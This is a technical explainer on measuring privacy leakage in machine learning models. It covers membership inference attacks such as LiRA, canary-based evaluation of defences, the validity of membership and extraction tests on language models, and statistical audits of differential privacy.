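Suppose the target gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, which is a score of 5. For an unusual image, the shadow models average 6 with the image in their training data and 2 without it. For a typical image, they average 6 and 5.5. If all the standard deviations are 1, Λ is about 55 for the unusual image, which is strong evidence of membership. For the typical image it is about 0.7, which is weak evidence that the image was not in the training data.

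By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test has a higher TPR at a given FPR than one based on the exact likelihood ratio. LiRA reduces each model to one number per record and assumes these numbers are normally distributed, so it only approximates that ratio, and a better attack may exist.

The table compares LiRA with three earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, as measured by Carlini and colleagues.

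| Attack | Accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Original shadow-model attack | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Attack on outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack on outliers makes confident guesses only about unusual images. It had the lowest accuracy of the four attacks but identified far more members than the first two.

A tester also cannot judge privacy from the gap between a model's training and test accuracy. Overfitted models tend to leak more, but Carlini and colleagues found classifiers with identical gaps on which membership inference attacks had true-positive rates that differed by a factor of 100.

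LiRA takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to train new models for each new batch of records. An offline version needs less computation. It trains only models without the record and measures how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member. Its TPR in the same test was 7.1%. A later attack, RMIA, is designed for attackers who can train only a few shadow models, and *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports that it matches LiRA when many are available. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes a testing toolkit from Meta that includes both attacks and can also turn attack rates into estimates of ε_DP. LiRA remains the main benchmark for new attacks, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026).

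### A defence that exposes one person

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) found three common faults in tests of privacy defences. Developers averaged privacy leakage over a whole dataset, used weak attacks or attacks not adapted to the defence, and compared their defences with poorly tuned versions of DP-SGD.

A defence called "name and shame" was invented to show the danger of averaging. Its only output is 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 if it is not. It is useless as a model, but it perfectly protects everyone except that person.

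Suppose the training data contains 25,000 people, including Anna, whose membership the defence reveals. An attacker who flags only Anna as a member has a true positive rate (TPR) of 1 ÷ 25,000, or 0.004%, and a false positive rate (FPR) of zero. If the attacker also flags a random 0.1% of everyone else, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is about 0.104%. Random guessing gives 0.1%, so the defence appears almost perfect. Adding more people to the training data would make it look even better, although Anna would be just as exposed.

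Measuring Anna's risk requires many training runs, about half of which include her record in the training data. Her individual TPR is the share of runs with her record in which the attack classifies her as a member, and her individual FPR is the share of runs without her record in which it does so.

Aerni and colleagues did this for every training image in CIFAR-10, using 20,000 undefended models, each trained on a random half of the images. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA's TPR was 4% over the whole dataset and 99.9% for the most exposed image. The most exposed images had wrong labels (people labelled "truck"), were ambiguous (a bird on a car) or were unusual (a boat on land).

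### Canaries in place of 20,000 models

Measuring a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% for a single record takes many models, because that rate means only one false alarm in every 1,000 training runs without that record. Few developers can train the 20,000 models needed, especially with a defence that slows training.

Aerni and colleagues reduced the number of models to 64 by testing 500 canaries at once. Each canary is in the training data of 32 models, and all 64 models train on the other 49,500 images. Every model serves as the target once, with the other 63 as shadow models. This gives 64 × 500 = 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% means 16 false alarms.

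The choice of canaries largely determines the result. With 500 random images, the TPR on undefended models would again be about 4%. With the 500 most exposed images, it was only 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few. With images given random wrong labels, it came close to the 99.9% measured for the most exposed image.

Canaries should also affect one another as little as possible. If all 500 were photographs of boats on land, the network would learn that boats can be on land, and each photograph would stand out less. Random wrong labels avoid this problem because they contain no pattern to learn.

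The canaries are a substitute for the most exposed real record, but Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that real records may be more or less exposed than canaries. Mislabelled canaries are reasonable for CIFAR-10, which already contains some mislabelled images, but they may exaggerate the risk for a hospital that has carefully checked its labels.

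### Five defences with adapted attacks

Aerni and colleagues used this method on five defences without useful guarantees, and designed the attack and the canaries to suit each one.

HAMP trains a network to be less confident, then replaces its scores for each query with random scores that keep the labels in the same order. LiRA relies on the scores, so its TPR over the whole dataset was only 2.1%. The researchers therefore used a label-only attack, the kind that had defeated MemGuard. Their attack submits 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image and records which ones the classifier labels correctly. A statistical model trained on the shadow models' answers turns this pattern into a membership score. The attack's TPR was nearly three times LiRA's over the whole dataset, and 28.5% on canaries with wrong labels. When the researchers switched off the random scores, LiRA did more than twice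 as well on the same canaries, so a better label-only attack might reveal a larger leak.

RelaxLoss limits overfitting by pushing the training loss back up whenever it falls below a target. Data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD) trains one network on the private data, then trains a second on artificial images labelled by the first. Some researchers had argued that DFKD protects privacy because the artificial images look different from the originals. Neither defence hides its scores, so the team used ordinary LiRA with mislabelled canaries. DFKD had the lowest TPR of the five defences over the whole dataset, at 1.3%, but its TPR on the canaries was 72.2%.

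SELENA trains 25 networks on overlapping parts of the data. A final network then learns each image's label from only those networks that did not train on the image. This protects a mislabelled image fairly well, with a TPR of 13.8%, unless the training data also contains a near-duplicate. Suppose a photograph of a dog is labelled "ship" and has a near-duplicate. Some of the networks that supply the near-duplicate's label have trained on the mislabelled photograph, and they pass on the wrong label to the final network. With canaries built from such pairs, the TPR rose to 52.7%, which is about as high as it could go because the near-duplicate was in the training data only half the time. CIFAR-10 contains near-duplicates with different labels, so this weakness is not purely artificial.

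Self-supervised learning (SSL), which is not specifically a privacy defence, first trains most of the network without labels to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. A simple classifier then learns from those outputs. Mislabelled images make poor canaries here because the first stage ignores labels. The researchers instead used small versions of ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, and measured how similar the outputs were for altered versions of each one. This attack needs access to the inner part of the network, so its results do not apply to an attacker who sees only the final scores.

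The table gives TPRs at an FPR of 0.1%. SimCLR and MoCo are two forms of SSL.

| Defence | Canaries | LiRA, whole dataset | Adapted test, canaries | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong labels | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |
| HAMP | Wrong labels | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | Wrong labels | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| DFKD | Wrong labels | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| SELENA | Wrong labels, with duplicates | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
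| SSL (SimCLR) | ImageNet photographs | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| SSL (MoCo) | ImageNet photographs | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | Strongest of three kinds | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | Strongest of three kinds | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | Strongest of three kinds | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.8% |

The whole-dataset figures would have been a poor basis for choosing a defence. DFKD leaked less than a fifth as much as SELENA across the whole dataset, but it leaked more than SELENA on the canaries.

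### DP-SGD as an empirical baseline

DP-SGD limits the size of each example's gradient and then adds random noise, so that no single example can influence training much. The noise reduces accuracy, and developers often justify a new defence by showing that it is more accurate than DP-SGD. However, none of the papers on the five defences compared its defence with a version of DP-SGD that exceeded 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Such comparisons typically use enough noise to give DP-SGD a meaningful privacy guarantee (ε_DP of 8 or less), although the new defences offer no guarantee.

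Aerni and colleagues instead tuned DP-SGD for high accuracy, with less noise and more recent training methods. The resulting ε_DP was above 3,000 at 88% accuracy and above 100 million at 91%. Guarantees this weak are useless in practice, so they treated DP-SGD as a purely empirical defence, like the others.

At 91.1% accuracy, DP-SGD was more accurate than HAMP, RelaxLoss and both forms of SSL, and leaked at most a third as much on the canaries. SELENA and DFKD were slightly more accurate but leaked over five times as much. When the researchers tried for higher accuracy, DP-SGD reached 91.8%, but its TPR rose to 63.2%, so SELENA was both more accurate and more private. Some leakage may be unavoidable at this level of accuracy, because a classifier may have to memorise rare training images to recognise similar ones.

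The comparison may favour DP-SGD because the researchers had no attack adapted to it. They ran LiRA on the finished model and reported the highest TPR among three kinds of canary. They know of no better attack for someone who sees only the finished model, but if one appears, an ε_DP in the thousands will offer no useful protection against it. The experiments were also limited to CIFAR-10.

DP-SGD is a reasonable minimum standard for new defences, such as the noise injection proposed in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025). Developers who claim that a new defence balances privacy and accuracy better should compare it with DP-SGD at similar accuracy, using attacks and canaries suited to each defence.

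### The case for population figures

A figure for the most exposed record does not measure how many people are at risk. Two defences may each have a TPR of 99.9% for that record, while one leaves five people exposed and the other five thousand. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know both the risk to the most exposed record and the number of people at risk. Song and Mittal recommend analysing individual records alongside the usual averages. Averages are also easier to measure precisely, because attacking each model produces guesses about thousands of records.

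Population figures need some care, however. Testers usually pool the scores of all records and apply one threshold, so an overall FPR of 0.1% may combine records with an FPR of 1% and others with an FPR of zero. Jälkö and colleagues correct this by first converting each score to

(s − μ_out) ÷ σ_out

with the sign reversed if membership lowers the score. If the scores are normally distributed, every record then has the same FPR at any given threshold. In their tests, ordinary pooling overstated the average leak. The corrected figure from 64 shadow models came close to the average they had measured record by record with 4,096 models.

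They also found that shadow models trained on random parts of one fixed dataset are too alike. If each model uses half the data, the scores may have only half the variance they would have with fresh data. The difference between members and non-members then looks about 1.4 times as large relative to the spread, which could raise a true AUC of 69% to a measured 76%. The simplest correction is to divide the measured variance by 1 minus the share of the data each model uses, though this can overcorrect because some of the variance comes from the training process itself. Aerni and colleagues found that keeping the other images fixed made little difference to their results, but they drew all those images from CIFAR-10, so their check does not rule out this bias.

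Another objection is that many tests use models that leak unusually easily. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) used standard methods to reduce overfitting in CIFAR-10 classifiers. LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 10.3% to 2.7%, while clean accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1%. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet reduced the TPR to 0.5% and raised accuracy to 97.0%. These methods are worth using before any special defence, but the TPRs are averages over the dataset and do not show how well the most exposed people are protected. RelaxLoss, for example, had a similar average TPR of 2.2% but a TPR of 74.1% on canaries.

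Jebreel and colleagues also measured precision, the share of accusations that are correct. It depends on π, the share of members among the people the attacker tests:

precision = π × TPR ÷ (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

An attack with a TPR of 4% and an FPR of 0.1% has a precision of about 98% if half the people tested are members, but only 29% if 1% are. An attacker also has to choose the threshold using shadow models, whereas many tests choose it using the target's own members and non-members. With a threshold chosen using shadow models, the attack on the less overfitted CIFAR-10 classifiers aimed for an FPR of 0.001% but averaged 0.033%. Its average precision was 91% when 10% of the records were members and 67% when 1% were. In the second case, a person could plausibly deny being a member, since a third of the accusations are wrong, but the attacker would still have learned a great deal, because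 that person's estimated chance of being a member would have risen from 1% to 67%.

The set of records that LiRA flagged at extremely low false positive rates also changed considerably when the researchers repeated the training. A developer who wants to find and protect the most exposed records should therefore combine several runs. Ranking records by likelihood ratio gave more stable results than using a fixed threshold, although even the top of the ranking varied between runs.

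## What makes a membership test on a language model valid?

A membership test on a language model needs a control group of texts that were not in the training data but otherwise resemble those that were. Testers of image classifiers can easily create one, because they train the models themselves and can leave out a random half of the images. Few people can afford to train a large language model just to test it, so researchers have often taken a finished model and used older texts as members and texts written after its training as non-members.

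When the members are old texts and the non-members are new ones, the two groups differ in more than membership. An attack might succeed because the model has memorised the members, or because the groups differ in dates, topics and style. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. If every training text began with the same phrase about a quick brown fox, anyone could pick out the members without using the model. To rule this out, members and non-members must come from the same distribution, so that nobody can use the texts alone to tell the groups apart.

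### Beaten without looking at the model

WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages from 2023 or later. The best published attack identified 43.2% of the members at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested methods that never query a model. At the same FPR, guessing "member" whenever a passage mentioned no date from 2023 or later identified 52.3% of the members. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a passage and not their order, identified 94.7%.

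Blind methods like these beat the best published attack on all eight test sets that Das and colleagues examined. The table shows five of them. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positives at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Project Gutenberg books | True positives at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
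| LAION-MI (image captions) | True positives at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers from two consecutive months | True positives at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The last margin is negligible, and the blind classifiers had the advantage of training on labelled members and non-members, so the attacks may still be using some information from the models. But the results do show that an attack can do well on these test sets even if the model leaks nothing.

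Some differences between members and non-members are hard to foresee. In the Gutenberg set, all the books in both groups were first published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg added the non-members to its website later, after changing its standard preface to link to files ending in ".html" instead of ".htm". In LAION-MI, the non-member captions are machine translations, so they lack some unusual characters found in the original captions.

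Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, independently found the same problem in six datasets. Their bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 99% on WikiMIA, 94% on BookMIA and 60% on a set of arXiv abstracts. At least ten new attacks relied on data of this kind.

The choice of non-members can make the same attack look weak or strong. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, attacked the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model using Wikipedia texts. When a random split separated members from non-members, the best attack had an AUC of 57.9%. When the non-members came from articles created in August 2023 or later, the same attack had an AUC of 79.6%.

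Researchers have also used flawed datasets to judge privacy defences. If an attack mainly detects dates, a defence that removed all memorisation would barely lower the attack's score, and so would look useless.

### Can an attack prove that a model trained on a text?

Authors and publishers who sue AI companies would like to use membership inference as evidence. *Position: Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that it cannot provide proof against a commercial model. The accuser would have to show that the attack has a low false positive rate, meaning that it would rarely give a positive result for a model that had not been trained on the text. Measuring that rate requires models trained on all the same data except the text in question. An outsider doesn't know what the other data was and could not afford the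 training.

An attack's false positive rate on other texts that the model has certainly never seen can differ from its rate on the text in question. Suppose that half of all models that never trained on a certain poem have a low loss on it by luck, while all of them have a high loss on other unseen texts. An attack that classifies a text as training data whenever the loss is low will have a false positive rate of zero on the other texts but 50% on the poem.

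Comparing a published text with unpublished alternatives also fails as a membership test, because publishing a text changes what the rest of the web contains. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia and fan pages, but not on the novels, would still assign a higher probability to the version of the text with "Harry Potter", because those pages use that name.

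Zhang and colleagues make exceptions for random canaries, watermarks and long verbatim copies. To use a canary, a publisher hides a meaningless string in an article, drawn at random from N possible strings. The publisher later ranks all N strings by the model's loss and makes an accusation if the hidden one is among the k lowest. If the model never saw the string, every string was equally likely to be the hidden one, so

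false positive rate ≤ k ÷ N

If there are 10,000 possible strings and the hidden string has one of the 100 lowest losses, the false positive rate is at most 1%. This holds only if the hidden string does not influence anything else in the training data, as it would if somebody quoted it.

A watermark spreads a similar random signal through a whole text. The publisher uses a random key to favour certain words, then tests whether the model has learned the same preference. Long verbatim copies are strong evidence of membership because the model could have continued the prompt in many other plausible ways.

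Developers can still use membership inference to test their own defences, because they control the training data and so can measure the false positive rate directly.

### Results with a proper control group

The simplest remedy is to split the data at random before training. The Pile, a public text collection, has a test set chosen this way, and the Pythia models were trained on the rest. Meeus and colleagues found that their bag-of-words classifier did little better than guessing on most parts of the Pile. The attacks also did little better than guessing, including five recent ones, whose AUCs against a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters ranged from 47% to 54%.

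Even after a random split, the non-members may not be entirely new to the model, because people repeat and quote one another. Duan and colleagues found that on average 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's held-out Wikipedia texts also appeared in its training data, as did 76.9% of those in its held-out GitHub code.

Removing the non-members that overlap most with the training data leaves an unusual set of texts. When Duan and colleagues kept only held-out arXiv texts with at most 20% overlap, the AUC of a simple loss attack rose from 52.7% to 78.7%. Meeus and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier reached 73% on arXiv texts filtered by the same rule, so much of the rise probably had nothing to do with memorisation.

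Inserting canaries, which are artificial sequences, into the training data largely avoids overlap between members and non-members. The training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, contains canaries generated by LLaMA-2 and repeated 10, 100 or 1,000 times. LLaMA-2 can also generate new sequences to serve as non-members. In Meeus and colleagues' tests, the AUC of one attack rose from 54% for canaries repeated 10 times to 70% for those repeated 1,000 times. These figures may overstate the risk to ordinary text, because the canaries were stranger than natural writing and few real passages appear 1,000 times. The attack also compared CroissantLLM with LLaMA-2, which may have affected the AUC because LLaMA-2 had generated the canaries.

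CheckMIABench, from June 2026, uses checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save during training. The tester attacks a checkpoint, treating texts used in training before it was saved as members and texts used afterwards as non-members. If the developers shuffled the training data, both sets of texts come from the same distribution. The method needs neither canaries nor a held-out test set.

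Wang and colleagues used Pythia checkpoints from just before the end of the first pass through the data. Blind classifiers had AUCs of 49.0% to 50.5%, as expected when the groups are well matched. Six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters scored between 48.7% and 51.3%, and none was significantly better than guessing. The method works only if the developer has published the checkpoints, the training data and its exact order. The makers of many open models, including Llama, have not published all three.

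Scores near 50% could mean that the models leak little or that the attacks are weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) therefore tested a likelihood-ratio attack called LiRA, which requires many shadow models, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random halves of their data. Against models trained typically, with one pass through about 20 tokens of text per parameter, LiRA's AUC ranged from 54.7% to 69.9%. For one small model, training twice on half as much text raised the AUC from 62.0% to 74.4%. LiRA clearly beat guessing, so the failure of attacks that need less compute is poor evidence that a model leaks nothing. Whether LiRA would do as well against today's much larger models is unknown.

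In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report a similar limit for attacks that need less compute, tested on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They matched members and non-members by vocabulary and length, and where possible by date and quality. A bag-of-words classifier then did no better than chance, with an average AUC of 50%, while the best of 18 attacks averaged 68%. Carefully selected maths problems were much easier to detect than other text. However, the researchers also removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data, and this kind of filter had distorted the arXiv texts. A bag-of-words classifier cannot detect every difference between members and non-members, so memorisation may not explain all of the best attack's success.

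### Extraction as a second measure

A membership test shows whether a tester can recognise training texts, and an extraction test shows whether the model will reproduce them. In the usual extraction test, the tester gives the model the beginning of a training passage, often 50 tokens, and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly.

extraction rate = training passages reproduced ÷ training passages tested

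The toolkit described by Melis and colleagues can also account for repeated attempts. If a model produces the right continuation with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1%, that chance reaches 63% after 1,000 attempts, so an extraction rate means little without the number of attempts. According to earlier work summarised in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), models memorise more when they are larger, when a passage appears more often in the training data and when the prompt contains more of the preceding text.

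Extraction tests need a control group too, because some text is easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested the largest OLMo 2 model on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 written later. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones (the false positive rate). About a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore be ordinary prediction. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so nearly all of those matches point to memorisation.

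The control passages were newer than the training passages, the same flaw that undermined WikiMIA. If newer text is harder to predict, the true share of lucky guesses among the 10-token matches is more than a quarter. A difference in date is much less likely to explain 50 tokens of exact copying.

A model can reproduce some of its training data even if membership attacks barely beat guessing, because the AUC is an average over all passages. Suppose a model has memorised 1% of its training passages so well that an attack always ranks them above non-members, while the other 99% look just like non-members. The AUC is then

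0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 50% = 50.5%

The standard errors in CheckMIABench are about 1.3 percentage points, so it could easily miss a leak that exposes 1% of the training passages. In a training set of a billion passages, that would be ten million. Reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate would make such a leak easier to see.

Membership inference can also succeed where extraction fails. Hayes and colleagues found that 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA most confidently labelled as members of one model's training data were members. Extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports a membership score as high as 0.97 for a model with an extraction rate of zero. A developer testing a defence therefore needs to measure both membership inference and extraction.

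A low extraction rate doesn't show that a model has memorised little. Cooper and colleagues examined how likely Llama 3.1 70B was to reproduce each passage of *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data. They compared the results with those for a newer book by the same author, after removing its quotations of older texts. The model was more likely to reproduce passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* than any passage in the newer book, which they treat as evidence of memorisation. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The least likely of the memorised passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand queries per second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. The 12.3% figure is a better guide to the risk of copying than the 68.5%, but it applies only to this way of prompting the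 model, and a better attack might extract more.

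## What can an audit of differential privacy show?

Differential privacy is a property of a training algorithm that limits how well any possible privacy attack can work, whereas a membership inference test measures only how well particular attacks work. Developers prove the limit mathematically. Auditors then attack models produced by the algorithm to check whether the attacks stay within the limit and how close to it they can get.

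### A limit on every attacker

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by a single record. Let M be a training algorithm that uses some randomness, so that training twice on the same data gives different models. M is (ε_DP, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε_DP × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

When ε_DP is small, adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any outcome. The δ term allows for rare failures. It has to be tiny, commonly 10⁻⁵, because an algorithm that published each training record with a probability of 1% would satisfy the definition with δ = 1%, and would publish about 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

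The limit on attackers follows in one step. Suppose D contains Anna's record and D′ does not. An attacker examines the trained model and guesses whether her record was used. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker guesses "member". The probability on the left is then the attacker's true positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is the false positive rate (FPR):

TPR ≤ e^ε_DP × FPR + δ

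This holds however the attacker guesses, even if they know every other record in the dataset. The same reasoning applied to guesses of "non-member" gives a second limit, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε_DP × (1 − TPR) + δ. The table shows what the two limits allow when δ is close to zero. The last column assumes that half the records tested are members.

| ε_DP | e^ε_DP | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest accuracy |
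|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 73.1% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

An attacker who initially thinks there is a 1% chance that Anna's record was used can become at most 2.7% sure if ε_DP is 1, but up to 97% sure if it is 8.

Two values of ε_DP are comparable only if their guarantees cover the same change to the dataset. The guarantee usually covers one record, so if a person contributed five photographs, an ε_DP of 1 per photograph can be as much as 5 for the person. Some developers define neighbouring datasets by replacing a record instead of adding or removing one. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so an ε_DP of 1 for adding or removing a record can be as much as 2 for replacing one.

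### From attack rates to a lower bound

An audit uses the same inequality in reverse. If an attack achieves a certain TPR and FPR, then

ε_DP ≥ ln((TPR − δ) ÷ FPR)

Suppose δ is close to zero, the TPR is at least 10% and the FPR is at most 0.1%. Then ε_DP is at least ln(0.1 ÷ 0.001) = ln 100, or about 4.6. This bound refutes a claim that ε_DP is 2 but is compatible with a claim that it is 8.

The auditor has to estimate both rates from a limited number of trials. In the simplest design, each trial for the FPR means training another model without the record. To conclude with 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 trials with no false positives. If the true FPR were 0.1%, the chance of seeing none in n trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which is about 5% when n is 3,000. If one false positive occurs, the auditor needs about 4,700 trials.

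A small audit cannot refute a large ε_DP, however good the attack is. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it, and the attack is right every time. With 95% confidence overall, the auditor can conclude only that the FPR is below 0.37% and the TPR above 99.63%, which gives an ε_DP of at least 5.6. This audit could not refute a developer's claim of 8, even if the claim were false.

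Many auditors get larger bounds from fewer trials by assuming that the attack's scores with and without the record roughly follow two overlapping normal curves, as they should when DP-SGD adds normally distributed noise. An auditor can then estimate the distance between the curves from moderate error rates and extrapolate to very low ones. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, warn that this extrapolation can inflate the bound and is not always formally valid.

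### Many runs or one

In a many-run audit, the auditor repeatedly trains on the same dataset with and without a single canary. The result depends on what the auditor can see and change. The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees the model after every training step, so a white-box auditor is given the same access and may insert an artificial gradient as the canary instead of an image. An auditor who sees only the finished model is closer to most real attackers but usually finds less leakage.

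Training thousands of models is impractical for all but small networks. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to get a valid bound from a single model:

1. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each one to decide whether to include it in the training data.
2. The auditor trains one model and gives every canary a score, such as how much the model's loss on it fell during training.
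3. The auditor guesses "included" for the canaries with the highest scores and "excluded" for those with the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.
4. The auditor counts the correct guesses and calculates the smallest ε_DP that could plausibly explain so many.

If δ is zero, each guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε_DP ÷ (e^ε_DP + 1), the highest accuracy in the table above. Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and 95 are correct. If ε_DP were 2.2, each guess would have at most a 90% chance of being right, and the chance of 95 or more correct guesses would be at most about 5%. The auditor can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that ε_DP is at least about 2.2.

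The guesses all concern the same model, so they are not independent, though some earlier auditors treated them as if they were. Steinke and colleagues proved that the limit on the number of correct guesses still holds, because the coin flips are independent.

A white-box audit of a CIFAR-10 classifier with a proven ε_DP of 4 gave a lower bound of 1.8, so the true value could have been anywhere between 1.8 and 4.

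### Closing the gap

Part of that gap came from the statistical method. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the 2023 method gives too low a bound even for the Gaussian mechanism, which adds normally distributed noise to a result and whose exact privacy level is known. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, trace the problem to how auditors select their guesses. The most confident guess out of thousands should be right much more often than a typical one, but earlier methods treated them alike. Accounting for each guess's rank brought the lower bound close to the proven value for several standard mechanisms.

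Other researchers have tried to improve the guesses themselves. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) uses a stronger attack for auditors who see only the finished model. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) is about designing canaries that interfere less with one another.

The white-box auditor in *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the noisy gradient points in each canary's direction at every training step, and adds up the results for each canary. The totals for included and excluded canaries form two nearly normal curves. The auditor estimates the centre and width of each curve and calculates the ε_DP that corresponds to the difference between them. This method uses the size of each total, which a yes-or-no guess about whether a canary was included ignores.

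For training on CIFAR-10 with a proven ε_DP of 8, this method gave a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with 3.3 from the method of Steinke and colleagues and 4.7 from a 2025 method by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri. Agrawal and colleagues then planted three errors in the training code, each of which raised the true ε_DP well above the claimed 8.

| Training code | True ε_DP | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
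|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the actual gradient limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps, same noise | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Each record used twice as often as assumed | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An audit detects an error only if its lower bound exceeds the claim of 8. The 2023 method missed all three errors, the 2025 method missed one, and the newest method missed none. The improvement depends on assuming that the scores are normally distributed. That assumption fitted the tested models well, but an error that changed the shape of their distribution could make the stated confidence level wrong.

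### The largest of several bounds

To turn scores into guesses, an auditor has to choose a threshold or, in a one-run audit, the number of guesses to make. In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (October 2026), Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues offered a correction to many published audits. They found that auditors often calculated a bound for each of several choices and reported the largest.

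Each bound alone has at most a 5% chance of being too high, but the largest of them has a higher chance. If an auditor tried 20 thresholds and the errors were independent, there would be up to a 64% chance that at least one bound was too high. In real audits the thresholds use the same scores, so the errors aren't independent and the effect is smaller. Dorseuil and colleagues measured the effect by simulating audits of a mechanism whose true privacy was known. In the worst setting, the reported bound was too high in 19.4% of 10,000 audits. The rate in that setting increased with the amount of data. It was 1.8% with 100 samples with the record and 100 without it, and 8.9% with 1,000 of each.

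They then repeated several published audits, calculating the bounds with both the original methods and valid ones. The table gives averages over 16 repetitions.

| Audit | Proven ε_DP | Largest bound | Best valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many runs, white-box | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Many runs, white-box | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| One run, Steinke and colleagues | 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| One run, Steinke and colleagues | 8 | 3.57 | 3.09 |
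| One run, Mahloujifar and colleagues | 8 | 5.18 | 4.39 |
| Many runs, finished model only | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |

For the method of Steinke and colleagues, the valid bound was 34% smaller at an ε_DP of 1 and 13% smaller at 8. The bias is smaller than these differences, because the valid methods are too cautious. In the simulations, the bounds from these methods were too high in less than 0.5% of audits, although 5% would have been acceptable. Steinke and colleagues had mentioned the problem in one version of their paper and said that lowering the stated confidence would fix it.

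The bias went unnoticed because most audits were so loose that even an inflated bound stayed below the proven ε_DP. It matters more as audits get tighter. A regulator who used the largest bound to check a correct program could wrongly accuse its developer in up to one audit in five, instead of one in twenty.

An auditor can avoid the bias by fixing the threshold in advance, or by choosing it on one part of the scores and calculating the bound on the rest. The auditor can also calculate each bound at a higher confidence level, for example 99.75% instead of 95% when comparing 20 thresholds. The K-fold method uses each part of the scores in turn to choose the threshold, and adjusts the confidence level for the number of turns. Dorseuil and colleagues recommend it as a default. It improved one early audit by up to 40%, even though that audit had already used a valid method.

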